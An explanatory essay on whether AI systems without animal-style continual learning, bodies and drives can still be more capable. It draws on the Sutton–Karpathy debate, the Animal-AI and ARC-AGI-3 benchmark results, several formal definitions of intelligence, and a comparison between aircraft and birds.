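# Can AI without animal-style intelligence be more capable? Objectives, search, and learned versus evolved solutions

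## The claim and the background it needs

Animals and trained AI systems are both products of optimisation, which repeatedly changes a design in ways that raise or lower some quantity. Natural selection produced animals, while engineers produce large language models (LLMs), neural networks that first learn to predict text and then usually train further on tasks and human preferences. LLMs can solve mathematics problems far beyond any animal, yet they lack much of what could be called animal-style intelligence: learning throughout life from one's own experience, controlling a body, and acting on inborn drives. Some researchers think this gap means LLMs are missing the core of intelligence. Others expect different processes with different objectives to produce different abilities, so they consider a missing animal ability poor evidence of low capability. Capability here means how well a system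 performs a stated range of tasks under stated conditions, however it does them.

### The exchange between Sutton and Karpathy

The question took its current form in the autumn of 2025, when Richard Sutton, winner of the 2024 Turing Award and a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published it as *Richard Sutton* on 26 September. Sutton said that LLMs start "in the wrong place" because they learn from records of what people wrote, which teach them what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, they have no goal, because predicting text changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, so a model has no standard for correcting itself once people are using it. Animals try things, see what happens and adjust. Sutton thought that anyone who understood a squirrel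 would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel suggested, as a compromise, that imitating people might give a model a good prior (what a learner assumes or can do before it meets the data in question), and that the model could then build on it by learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that prior knowledge is a first guess at some truth and that text prediction contains no truth for the guess to be about. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which suggested to him that they had a goal. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he distinguished mathematics from the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

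Sutton had already argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that improve as computing power grows. Many LLM developers took the essay as support for building ever larger models, but Sutton told Patel that he expected LLMs to become another example of methods that lose to more general ones.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, replied within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He agreed that nobody yet has a single clean algorithm that learns from experience alone, since people write the text that LLMs learn from, select the later training examples and tune the practice tasks. But he doubted that animals prove such an algorithm possible. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and he did not believe that it learns to do so from nothing.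 He argued that evolution had already provided most of the ability. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can use the internet's documents to avoid starting from nothing. He called the result a "ghost", an imperfect replica distilled from human writing, and suggested that it might be to animals what aeroplanes are to birds.

Karpathy went further on 29 November in *The space of minds*, where he described animal intelligence as a single point, or a small cloud of points, in a large space of possible intelligences. He compared the pressures that shaped animals, such as survival and reproduction, with those that shape LLMs, and judged this difference more important than differences in hardware or learning algorithm. But in an October interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, he said that AI agents could not do an employee's job partly because they lacked continual learning, the ability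 to keep learning from experience during use. He thought that developers should make their systems somewhat more animal-like over time.

In July 2026, Sutton put his view into practice by leaving the company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His new company, Oak Lab, eventually aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts of power, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

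### Natural selection, neural networks and training

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass their differences to their offspring, and leave more or fewer descendants because of those differences. Suppose that beetles living on dark bark are either dark or pale and inherit their colour from their parents. Birds spot the pale ones more easily, so dark beetles leave on average 1.1 surviving offspring for every one left by pale beetles. If one beetle in a hundred is dark at the start, the ratio of dark to pale grows by a tenth each generation, and after 100 generations more than 99 per cent of the beetles are dark. Fitness is an organism's or gene's expected contribution to later generations, relative to its rivals, so a dark beetle's fitness is 1.1 times a pale one's. The population changed because dark beetles left more surviving offspring, without any beetle learning anything.

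A neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after an adjustment such as turning negative sums into zero. A unit for spotting junk mail might multiply the number of times "prize" appears by 2, then subtract 3 if the sender is in the address book. An email that contains "prize" twice scores 4 from a stranger and 1 from someone in the address book. The 2 and the −3 are parameters, also called weights, and what a network does depends on their values. One version of Meta's Llama 3, an LLM that Patel discussed with Karpathy, has 70 billion parameters.

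Nobody could set so many numbers by hand, so developers use gradient descent, which changes all of a network's parameters in small steps in the direction that most reduces its error. The smallest possible case has one parameter, w, and predicts y as w times x. If the only training example has x = 2 and y = 6, the right value of w is 3.

- At the starting value w = 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16.
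- The slope of the squared error at that point is 4(2w − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that the error falls as w rises.
- The rule is to subtract a small multiple of the slope, here 0.05 times, so w moves from 1 to 1.8 and the squared error drops to 5.76.
- The next step takes w to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.07. Further steps bring w ever closer to 3.

In an LLM the same kind of calculation yields a slope for every parameter, and all of them move together.

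Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training an LLM. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 20 per cent. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, so if that token is "Paris", the error is about 1.61. If a step of gradient descent raises the probability to 25 per cent, the error falls to about 1.39. Meta trained Llama 3 this way on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Patel. Karpathy says in the same interview that the network gains a store of knowledge, which he compares to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and general procedures for completing patterns, which let it use new material in a conversation while its parameters stay fixed.

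In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. It doesn't need a text to copy. The reward can be anything, and Sutton's examples to Patel were winning for a chess player and perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel. A chess player receives the reward only at the end of the game, which makes it hard to tell the good moves from the bad ones. In Sutton's remedy, called temporal difference learning, the learner predicts the final outcome throughout the game. If taking an opponent's piece raises the predicted chance of winning, the rise counts as an immediate reward for the move.

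Developers now apply reinforcement learning to LLMs after pretraining. A model might attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program checks the answers, and training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), judged that training on such automatically checkable rewards became the major new stage of LLM development in 2025. He also said that it led models to develop strategies that resemble reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. An LLM trained this way no longer only imitates text, although pretraining is still its starting point.

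### The argument from different objectives and different searches

Karpathy made his case informally. It can be written as the following steps, including one assumption he left implicit.

1. What an optimised system can do depends on its objective and on which designs the search can reach.
2. AI training differs from natural selection in both.
3. So trained systems can lack abilities that animals have, and can have abilities that no animal has.
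4. The missing abilities are not prerequisites for the others.

Conclusion: lacking animal-style intelligence does not show lesser capability in every important respect.

In the first premise, an objective is the quantity that an optimising process raises or lowers. The thing produced need not have this as its goal. Gradient descent lowers prediction error whether or not Sutton is right that the resulting network has no goals, just as selection spread dark colouring among beetles that were not trying to be dark. The second half of the premise concerns the search, which may miss a useful design because it has no route to it. The usual example is the wheel, which animals lack even though engineers find it indispensable.

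The third step concerns only what can happen. Two processes with different objectives might still produce the same abilities, if many objectives reward those abilities and both searches can find them. But the step removes the expectation that a trained system must acquire abilities in the order that animals did, learning mathematics only after it can do everything a squirrel can. Patel had remarked to Sutton how odd it is that all mammals learn continually and AI systems do not, while AI systems solve hard mathematics problems and almost no animal can. Sutton called this Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for animals is often hard for machines, and the other way round.

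Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. For abilities that a trained system already has, the premise may look trivially true. If a model proves a theorem without learning continually, then proving that theorem does not require continual learning. Sutton disputes this kind of argument. He told Patel that LLMs mimic "things that have a model of the world: people". On this view, the animal abilities were still needed, but earlier, in the people whose writing the model learned from. Karpathy partly agrees. He calls LLMs a first contact with non-animal intelligence, though one still rooted in human artefacts. The premise is harder to establish for abilities that no trained system yet has, such as doing a new job for years or making discoveries in fields where nobody can supply examples.

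The conclusion is only that a system isn't necessarily less capable wherever it matters just because it doesn't learn as an animal does. This does not imply that LLMs are more capable than animals overall, and continual learning or a body might still make LLMs much better.

### The opposing argument

Sutton's case is strongest when it starts from what intelligence is for. He favours the definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Here is his case in the same form as the argument above:

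1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour to what happens.
2. The world is so much larger than any agent that no training beforehand can cover what the agent will meet.
3. So an intelligent system must have goals, test its expectations against events, and go on learning for as long as it acts. Animals do this, and systems trained on human data and then frozen do not.
4. Without these abilities a system depends on knowledge that people already have, which is finite, and it cannot tell which of its own new ideas are good.

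Conclusion: the missing abilities are the core of intelligence, and systems without them will hit a ceiling.

Sutton and Khurram Javed call the second premise the big world hypothesis. After founding Oak Lab together, they defended it in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their interviewer suggested that developers could escape the limits of human text by generating artificial data. Javed asked what data would teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does. Experts would first have to work out how to make such data, so human expertise would still limit what the drone could learn. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need the experts. Sutton added that any simulated world is tiny beside the real one. An assistant can find out what a particular person will want only by dealing with that person.

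Sutton thinks the industry has already reached the ceiling. In a July 2026 speech, reported by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"), he said that developers had used up many of the high-quality sources of human data and that learning from such data cannot generate new knowledge. His favourite precedent is Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo began from human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which trained without them, beat it. Karpathy finds the precedent weak because Go is a simple, closed environment, unlike the world.

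Sutton counts fewer systems as lacking the core abilities, and so as subject to the ceiling, than his remarks about a wrong starting place suggest. In a speech covered by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and said that "ordinary" generative AI lacks the evaluation. He credited several systems that do have it with true discovery, including AlphaProof, which works on mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and Claude Code, an LLM-based programming agent whose programs either run correctly or fail. Neither has a squirrel's body or drives. Sutton still thinks LLMs lack learning that continues in use. He complained to Sequoia Capital that their weights never change while they are talking to people, and he put LLMs at roughly a quarter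 of intelligence.

Patel came to think that the two camps were closer than they had sounded in the interview. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) accepted that LLMs have real gaps, including the lack of continual learning, but argued that there is no sharp line between imitation and reinforcement learning, and that pretraining may be a necessary stage on the way to something better, as fossil fuels were. Sutton's alternative is also unfinished, since he says in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms cannot yet learn continually either.

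## What animals can do that trained systems do not

Animal-style intelligence combines several abilities. A squirrel that meets a new guard on a bird feeder tries several ways past it and remembers the one that worked, which is an example of continual learning. It controls its body on branches that bend and sway. It judges where things are and how they will move, and researchers can test this understanding of space and objects separately from body control. It also acts on inborn drives such as hunger, curiosity and a fear of hawks. Animals have all of these, but AI systems have them to very different degrees, so each needs its own comparison.

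### Continual learning and the big world hypothesis

Animals keep learning throughout their lives. When Nathaniel Hunt and colleagues (2021) had wild fox squirrels leap from flexible rods to a perch, the squirrels adjusted to unfamiliar rods within a few jumps. Learning can also replace very old habits. Sutton's co-founder Javed told Sequoia Capital that people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, cannot walk at first because they have always relied on that sense to do so. Over two or three years, he said, they can relearn to walk by watching their feet.

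An LLM's parameters stay fixed while people use it, and only its context changes. The context is the text the model works from, including the conversation so far and any notes or files that the surrounding software adds. Javed accepts that new context changes what a model does next, but he doesn't call this learning, because training has already settled how the model will respond to any context. He does count it as learning when the coding tool Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the model's parameters on the whole batch. But he thinks this is inefficient, since a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

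Developers use large batches partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network learned before. Suppose a network with two parameters predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and has learned from the example x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, y = 4 that both parameters should be 2. Now it trains only on a new example, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, y = 3. Gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 2, since w₂ has no effect on this example. The network gets the new example right, but on the old one it now predicts 5 instead of 4. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to 1 would have fit both examples, but training on the new example alone doesn't lower w₂. In a network with billions of parameters, training on one new example can change the predictions for many old ones.

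Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own step size, learned by the network, so that most parameters barely move when a new example arrives. Networks can also lose the ability to learn at all, and to prevent this he would keep adding fresh units with random weights, a method called continual backprop. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on a long series of image-classification tasks and found that accuracy on each new task fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Those networks were far smaller than an LLM, and Javed thinks that developers would have to train a new LLM from scratch to use the remedies, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start of training.

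Sutton and Javed want all this because of the big world hypothesis. The world contains other agents, and Javed points out that two equally complex systems cannot fully model each other, so an agent can only approximate the world. A good approximation suits the part of the world the agent is in, so the approximation has to change when the agent moves or its surroundings change.

This is a good argument that fixed behaviour will not be enough, but it doesn't show that the parameters have to change, or how often. A network with fixed parameters can also adjust to its surroundings by keeping notes, and periodic retraining may be fast enough where the world changes slowly. Sequoia's interviewer raised self-driving cars, which several newer companies train mainly in simulation before correcting for the real world. Javed replied that engineers had to notice each mismatch between simulation and road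 and fix the simulator themselves, and he asked why the agent could not do that itself. The cars do drive, so his objection is mostly about the human labour this method requires.

### Bodies and inborn drives

Sutton and Javed think that body control in particular has to come from experience, because nobody can show an infant how its muscles should twitch. Javed told Sequoia that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out, because his mouth is different. Supervised learning, in which a learner copies examples of the right output, therefore cannot explain how animals learn to move.

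However, it can explain much of how robots learn. A person can operate a robot by remote control while a computer records the motor commands, which gives the robot the examples that an infant lacks. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that it had trained a robot model on such demonstrations, then on human corrections and the robot's own practice. On the hardest tasks, adding corrections and practice more than doubled the work done per hour, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The robot's parameters changed between rounds of practice and stayed fixed while it worked. Given the pace of the field, these results are a lower bound for late 2026. They are still some way short of what animals do, since a robot at a coffee machine works in a place that people have arranged for it.

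Anthony Zador and colleagues (2023) proposed a more demanding standard, the embodied Turing test. In Turing's test, a machine has to converse well enough to pass for a person. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to match the real animal's skill in the physical world. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The robots of late 2025 would have failed this test badly. Zador and colleagues favour it because animals cope with surroundings that nobody has prepared for them, switch flexibly between tasks, and use very little energy.

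Drives are harder to compare, because the same behaviour can have different causes. With animals, experimenters remove the chance to learn and see what remains. Mice raised in a laboratory run for shelter or freeze when a dark disc expands above them, although they have never seen a hawk. Rats will explore a maze with no food in it, and if food appears later they soon reach it by a short route, so they had learned the layout without any reward. An LLM has no body to protect or feed. Engineers can give a learning system something like curiosity by rewarding it whenever its predictions are wrong. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained an agent this way, and it got partway through a level of Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game. But a system may not need a drive of its own when a person can tell it what to do. That depends partly on whether LLMs have goals in Sutton's sense,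 which is a question about their training objectives.

### The squirrel argument and Moravec's paradox

Sutton claims that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence because of what people and squirrels share. In his interview with Patel, he called language "a small veneer on the surface". People were animals before they could speak, and infants wave their hands and move their eyes without examples to copy. He also thinks squirrels are capable of abstraction, and told Sequoia that they can always get into a bird feeder, whatever obstacles its owner puts in the way.

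Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, and that anyone trying to reproduce intelligence should want to know why humans can. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting. A hunter has to find the seal, make the bait and prepare the food safely, and no one could reason all of that out alone. People learn it by imitating their elders, and the knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton agreed with the account but called this kind of learning a small thing on top of trial and error.

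Moravec's paradox seems to support Sutton. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. His explanation was that natural selection has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are not yet very good at it, which is why it feels difficult to us.

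If Moravec was right, most of the work of producing human intelligence went into the abilities that people share with squirrels. That would make those abilities hard to produce, but Sutton's argument also requires that a system cannot do the later things well without them. Evolution had to produce them first, because human ancestors needed to move and eat long before anyone could do algebra, but engineers can follow a different order. Computers did arithmetic decades before robots could walk reliably, and Moravec's paradox is itself a list of cases in which machines gained the later-evolved ability first. The squirrel argument therefore explains how people became intelligent better than it predicts what machines must do. It could still be right about machines if abstract ability without the animal foundation failed as soon as a problem was unlike anything people had written about. Researchers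 can test that by putting LLMs into unfamiliar worlds.

### LLMs in an animal laboratory

One such world is Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena in which a player moves around collecting rewards. The rewards are green or yellow balls that stand for food, and the obstacles include ramps, tunnels and transparent walls. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes 900 tasks inspired by research on animal cognition. Some test whether the player understands that food still exists when it is out of sight, and the hardest require using objects as tools.

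Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then among the best models, on 40 of these tasks, four from each of ten levels. Fifty-nine children aged six to ten had already attempted the same tasks. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands, such as turning 90 degrees or going forward ten steps, and could also write down its reasoning. It received another picture after the commands had run.

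The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels, which involve fetching food and choosing between rewards, but only occasionally passed tasks on the harder levels. The children did better throughout. Showing the models a worked example made no notable difference overall, although GPT-4o improved enough on the third level to reach the bottom of the children's range.

It is hard to say how much of this gap came from a lack of physical understanding. The children could steer at every moment, while the models had to choose a series of movements and got no visual feedback until it ended, so a model that turned all the way around could miss food to its side. Models often aimed almost correctly but went just past the target. They had at most 30 sets of commands per task and started each task afresh, whereas the children could learn from one arena to the next. The comparison therefore tested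 control and continual learning as well as physical understanding, and Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledged that control might have been the larger problem on some tasks. The models are also more than two years old, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

Systems trained specially for Animal-AI did not do very well either. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), the best entries in the environment's 2019 competition were significantly worse than a child in every category except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity (judging quantities). The paper introduced a successor in which the player has limbs, so the test is closer to an animal's situation and steering is a bigger part of it.

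### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, by contrast makes control as simple as possible. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a handful of keys, undo a move and sometimes click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The test is difficult because nobody explains the game. The player has to find out what the keys do, which shapes are objects and what counts as winning, then apply this knowledge to later, harder levels. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents. The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it wanted to test, but its standard prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, so the model only has to work out what counts as winning, not decide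 to pursue it.

The foundation says that people can solve all of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two of them completed. For each level, the scorers divide the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the AI took, and square the result, so an AI that tries everything until something works scores almost nothing. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 100 scores (10/100)² = 1 per cent, and one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones score zero.

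When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the problem to memory. The Decoder reported that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model could not see why it had made its earlier moves. OpenAI ran the games again, keeping that reasoning and summarising older material instead of cutting it off. The score roughly tripled, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that it used a standard setup to compare companies' models fairly.

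ARC Prize now publishes results for both the standard and adapted setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted score for November comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard one from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

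| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. In the adapted setup, however, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

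GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game, in which it recorded where things were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In a separate trial, it could also write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened, and corrected its model of the game while its parameters stayed fixed. This bears on Sutton's claim to Patel that an LLM would not be surprised by events and would not change because of them.

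Other systems have taken a similar approach. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had LLMs write each game's rules as a program, test it against the record of play and plan with it. Their 99 per cent comes from the easier public games, which ARC Prize does not treat as a measure of progress. They also reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that records confirmed and rejected hypotheses in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics processor without training on the test games.

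These games are still very different from a natural environment such as a forest. ARC Prize itself says that they have fixed rules and clear endings, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, called GPT-6 Astra impressive but said the key question was how robust its world-modelling is, and he expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). Most of the games take a person a few minutes, so they test learning within an episode and provide little evidence about learning over a lifetime.

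### Whether the missing abilities are prerequisites

The argument from different objectives depends on its fourth premise, that the abilities AI lacks are not prerequisites for the ones it has or might gain. LLMs with fixed parameters now prove hard theorems and write large programs, which seems to support this premise.

Sutton's reply, as he told Patel, is that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the world. A mathematician working in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, knows exactly what each permitted step will do to the proof, just as a chess player knows what each move will do to the board. The difficulty is choosing the steps. In the physical world, an agent has to learn what its actions do before it can plan, and Sutton thinks animals excel at this and LLMs fail. If he is right about mathematics, LLMs' success at it can't refute him, because mathematics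 doesn't test this ability. Programming is a less clear case because, although a programming language has exact rules, a programmer who takes over a large, badly documented system often has to run it to discover how it behaves.

Speaking to Sequoia, Sutton went further and said that the field had no instances of a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he allowed that there was probably some counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, is a well-known one. It learned to play Go, chess and Atari games without knowing their rules, by building its own model of what would happen and searching through it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that also discover their own abstractions, the concepts in which the model is expressed. MuZero may not qualify, because it predicts one move at a time. GPT-6 Astra is a stronger candidate, because it decided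 for itself what to track in each game and made up a notation for it. As Sutton could point out, Astra assembled that notation from ideas such as coordinates and rotation, which it had picked up from human writing. But that concerns where its prior came from, and Astra still learned an unfamiliar world by acting in it.

The ARC-AGI-3 results support half of Sutton's view. Learning from the consequences of one's own actions seems necessary in an unfamiliar world, and models did much worse when the setup discarded part of what they had worked out. But the models did not have to update their parameters to learn. When a task fits in the context, context and notes can replace continual learning, and on these games they work well enough for models to beat most people.

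Notes and retraining are less convincing as substitutes for continual learning over longer periods. Notes can hold facts and rules, but much of what a practised person has learned is hard to write down. Someone who has lost proprioception can read in a minute that they should watch their feet, but still needs years before they can walk. Retraining can turn experience into skill, but companies generally do it on data from many users, and less often than an individual learns. Neither method suits a new employee's first year, which produces too much experience to reread before every decision, most of it too specific to one office for a developer to bother including in the next model. A direct test would be to keep an agent in one job for a year, taking notes, and then compare its error rate with that of an identical new agent given the same notes. If the two did equally well, whatever the first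 had learned would be in the notes. To show that continual learning adds something, a third agent, whose parameters had changed throughout the year, would have to beat them both.

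## What it means for one system to be more capable than another

It is easy to compare two agents' error rates in the same job, but much harder to compare an AI system with an animal or a person across everything they do. One reason is that people in this dispute use "capable" and "intelligent" to mean four different things: performance on a particular task, breadth across tasks, efficiency in acquiring new skills, and the ability to achieve goals in many environments. A system can be ahead on one and behind on another.

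### Four measures and an invented example

Suppose that two systems have the following results.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems (out of 100) | 90 | 30 |
| Translating letters (out of 100) | 80 | 40 |
| Carrying a tray across a crowded room (out of 100) | 10 | 70 |
| Practice games needed to play a new card game well | 10,000 | 50 |

A is better at theorems and letters, and B is better with trays, so which one is more capable at these tasks overall depends on how much weight each task gets. If A were better at all three, it would be more capable at them whatever the weights. With equal weights, A averages 60 and B about 47. A restaurant might give trays 60 per cent of the weight and the other tasks 20 per cent each, which would put B ahead by 56 to 40 without any change in either system.

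Breadth has a similar problem, because the number of tasks a system can do depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50, A can do two of the three tasks and B only one. If it is 25, B can do all three, while A can still do only two.

Averaging test scores also assumes that a point on one test is worth a point on another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Ten more points on one test might take a far bigger improvement than ten more points on another, so people who agree on how to weight the tests can still disagree about how far ahead the higher-scoring system is.

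The last row of the table measures learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can produce almost any level of skill by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. A system rates higher the more the tasks require it to generalise from what it has already seen, and the less prior knowledge and experience it needs to master them. By this standard B is more intelligent than A at card games, provided B didn't already know a similar game, though A might still be the better player once it has finished practising.

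The fourth measure, the ability to achieve goals, comes from McCarthy's definition, which Sutton favours. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a similar idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1.
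- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and it halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe and has a weight of 1/8, and a more complex one that takes 5 bits and has a weight of 1/32. One agent expects a reward of 0.4 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complex one, for a weighted total of about 0.081. Another expects 0.6 and 0.3, for a total of about 0.084. The second agent scores higher, although it does far worse in the complex environment, because the simple one counts four times as much.

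Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal. Legg and Hutter also measure an environment's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, which depends on the programming language, so a different language can change the ranking of two agents. Legg and Veness explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the score is computable only in the limit, so nobody can calculate it exactly and a practical test is hard to build.

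These definitions rank an LLM and a squirrel differently. The LLM is better at proving theorems and the squirrel at jumping between branches. Which has more breadth depends on how one counts tasks. The LLM is much broader if every school subject is a separate task and everything that happens in a tree is a single one, but a biologist could divide the squirrel's day into hundreds of tasks. On Chollet's measure, the squirrel scores higher if the LLM needed far more data for each skill, though the comparison has to allow for what the squirrel inherited. On Legg and Hutter's measure, skill in any particular forest would add almost nothing to the squirrel's score, because a realistic forest would take an enormously long program to specify. Sutton and his critics can therefore agree on everything the LLM and the squirrel can do and still disagree about which is more intelligent.

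### Aircraft and birds

Karpathy suggested that LLMs might be to animals what aeroplanes are to birds. Flight is a useful test of the four measures because human design and natural selection have both produced things that fly, and flight is much easier to measure than thought.

Aircraft fly faster than birds and can carry heavier loads. A Boeing 747 cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, while a common swift, one of the fastest birds in level flight, reaches about 110. Fernandez (2020) gives the 747-400 an empty weight of about 184 tonnes and a maximum take-off weight of about 397 tonnes, so it can take off with fuel, passengers and cargo that together weigh more than the empty aircraft. Few birds could take off with a load as heavy as themselves.

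The gap in energy use is smaller, and it favours birds. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines. Based on its figures, a wandering albatross uses roughly 330 to 710 joules to move each kilogram of its own weight one kilometre, while the 747, the most efficient of the machines, uses about 1,200 to 2,600. The albatross is therefore between two and eight times as efficient.

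Whether a monarch butterfly is more efficient than a 747 depends on the unit. The butterfly is less efficient per kilogram moved, but if weight is ignored, it flies between about 48 million and 286 million times as far on the same amount of energy. *flights of wonder* estimates that a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. An airline would use the first measure because it has to carry passengers, but the second is enough for a butterfly, which only has to move itself.

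Birds are clearly better than airliners at manoeuvring and self-repair, although neither ability has an agreed unit of measurement. A sparrow can land on a twig, while a 747 needs a long runway. A bird heals small wounds, grows new feathers, finds its own food and reproduces, whereas an airliner depends on mechanics for repairs, refineries for fuel and factories for replacements.

A machine can greatly outdo animals at some things without first matching them at others. Aircraft carry passengers across oceans but can't perch like a sparrow. Engineers could leave perching out because lift and speed don't depend on it. Sutton and Karpathy disagree about whether reasoning is similarly independent of continual learning or a body, and the example of aircraft can't resolve that disagreement.

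There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the analogy. AI Impacts called its results weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because nobody had designed these machines purely for energy efficiency, and albatrosses' bodies have many other functions too. It meant flight to be one case among many, but its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists about thirty candidate problems, from jumping to storing energy, and reports no results for the wider project.

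Birds and aircraft face the same aerodynamics, which makes them easier to compare than minds. The engineer Adrian Bejan found that larger birds and aircraft tend to be faster and more efficient (*Development Of Airplanes Is Like Biological Evolution, Engineer Says*, Inside Science, 2014). The physiologist Robert Blake told Inside Science that Bejan's models suit an albatross, which seldom flaps, but give "ludicrous results" for a hummingbird. If such models can fail for some birds, we should expect more trouble when comparing minds, because thought has no accepted equivalent of aerodynamics.

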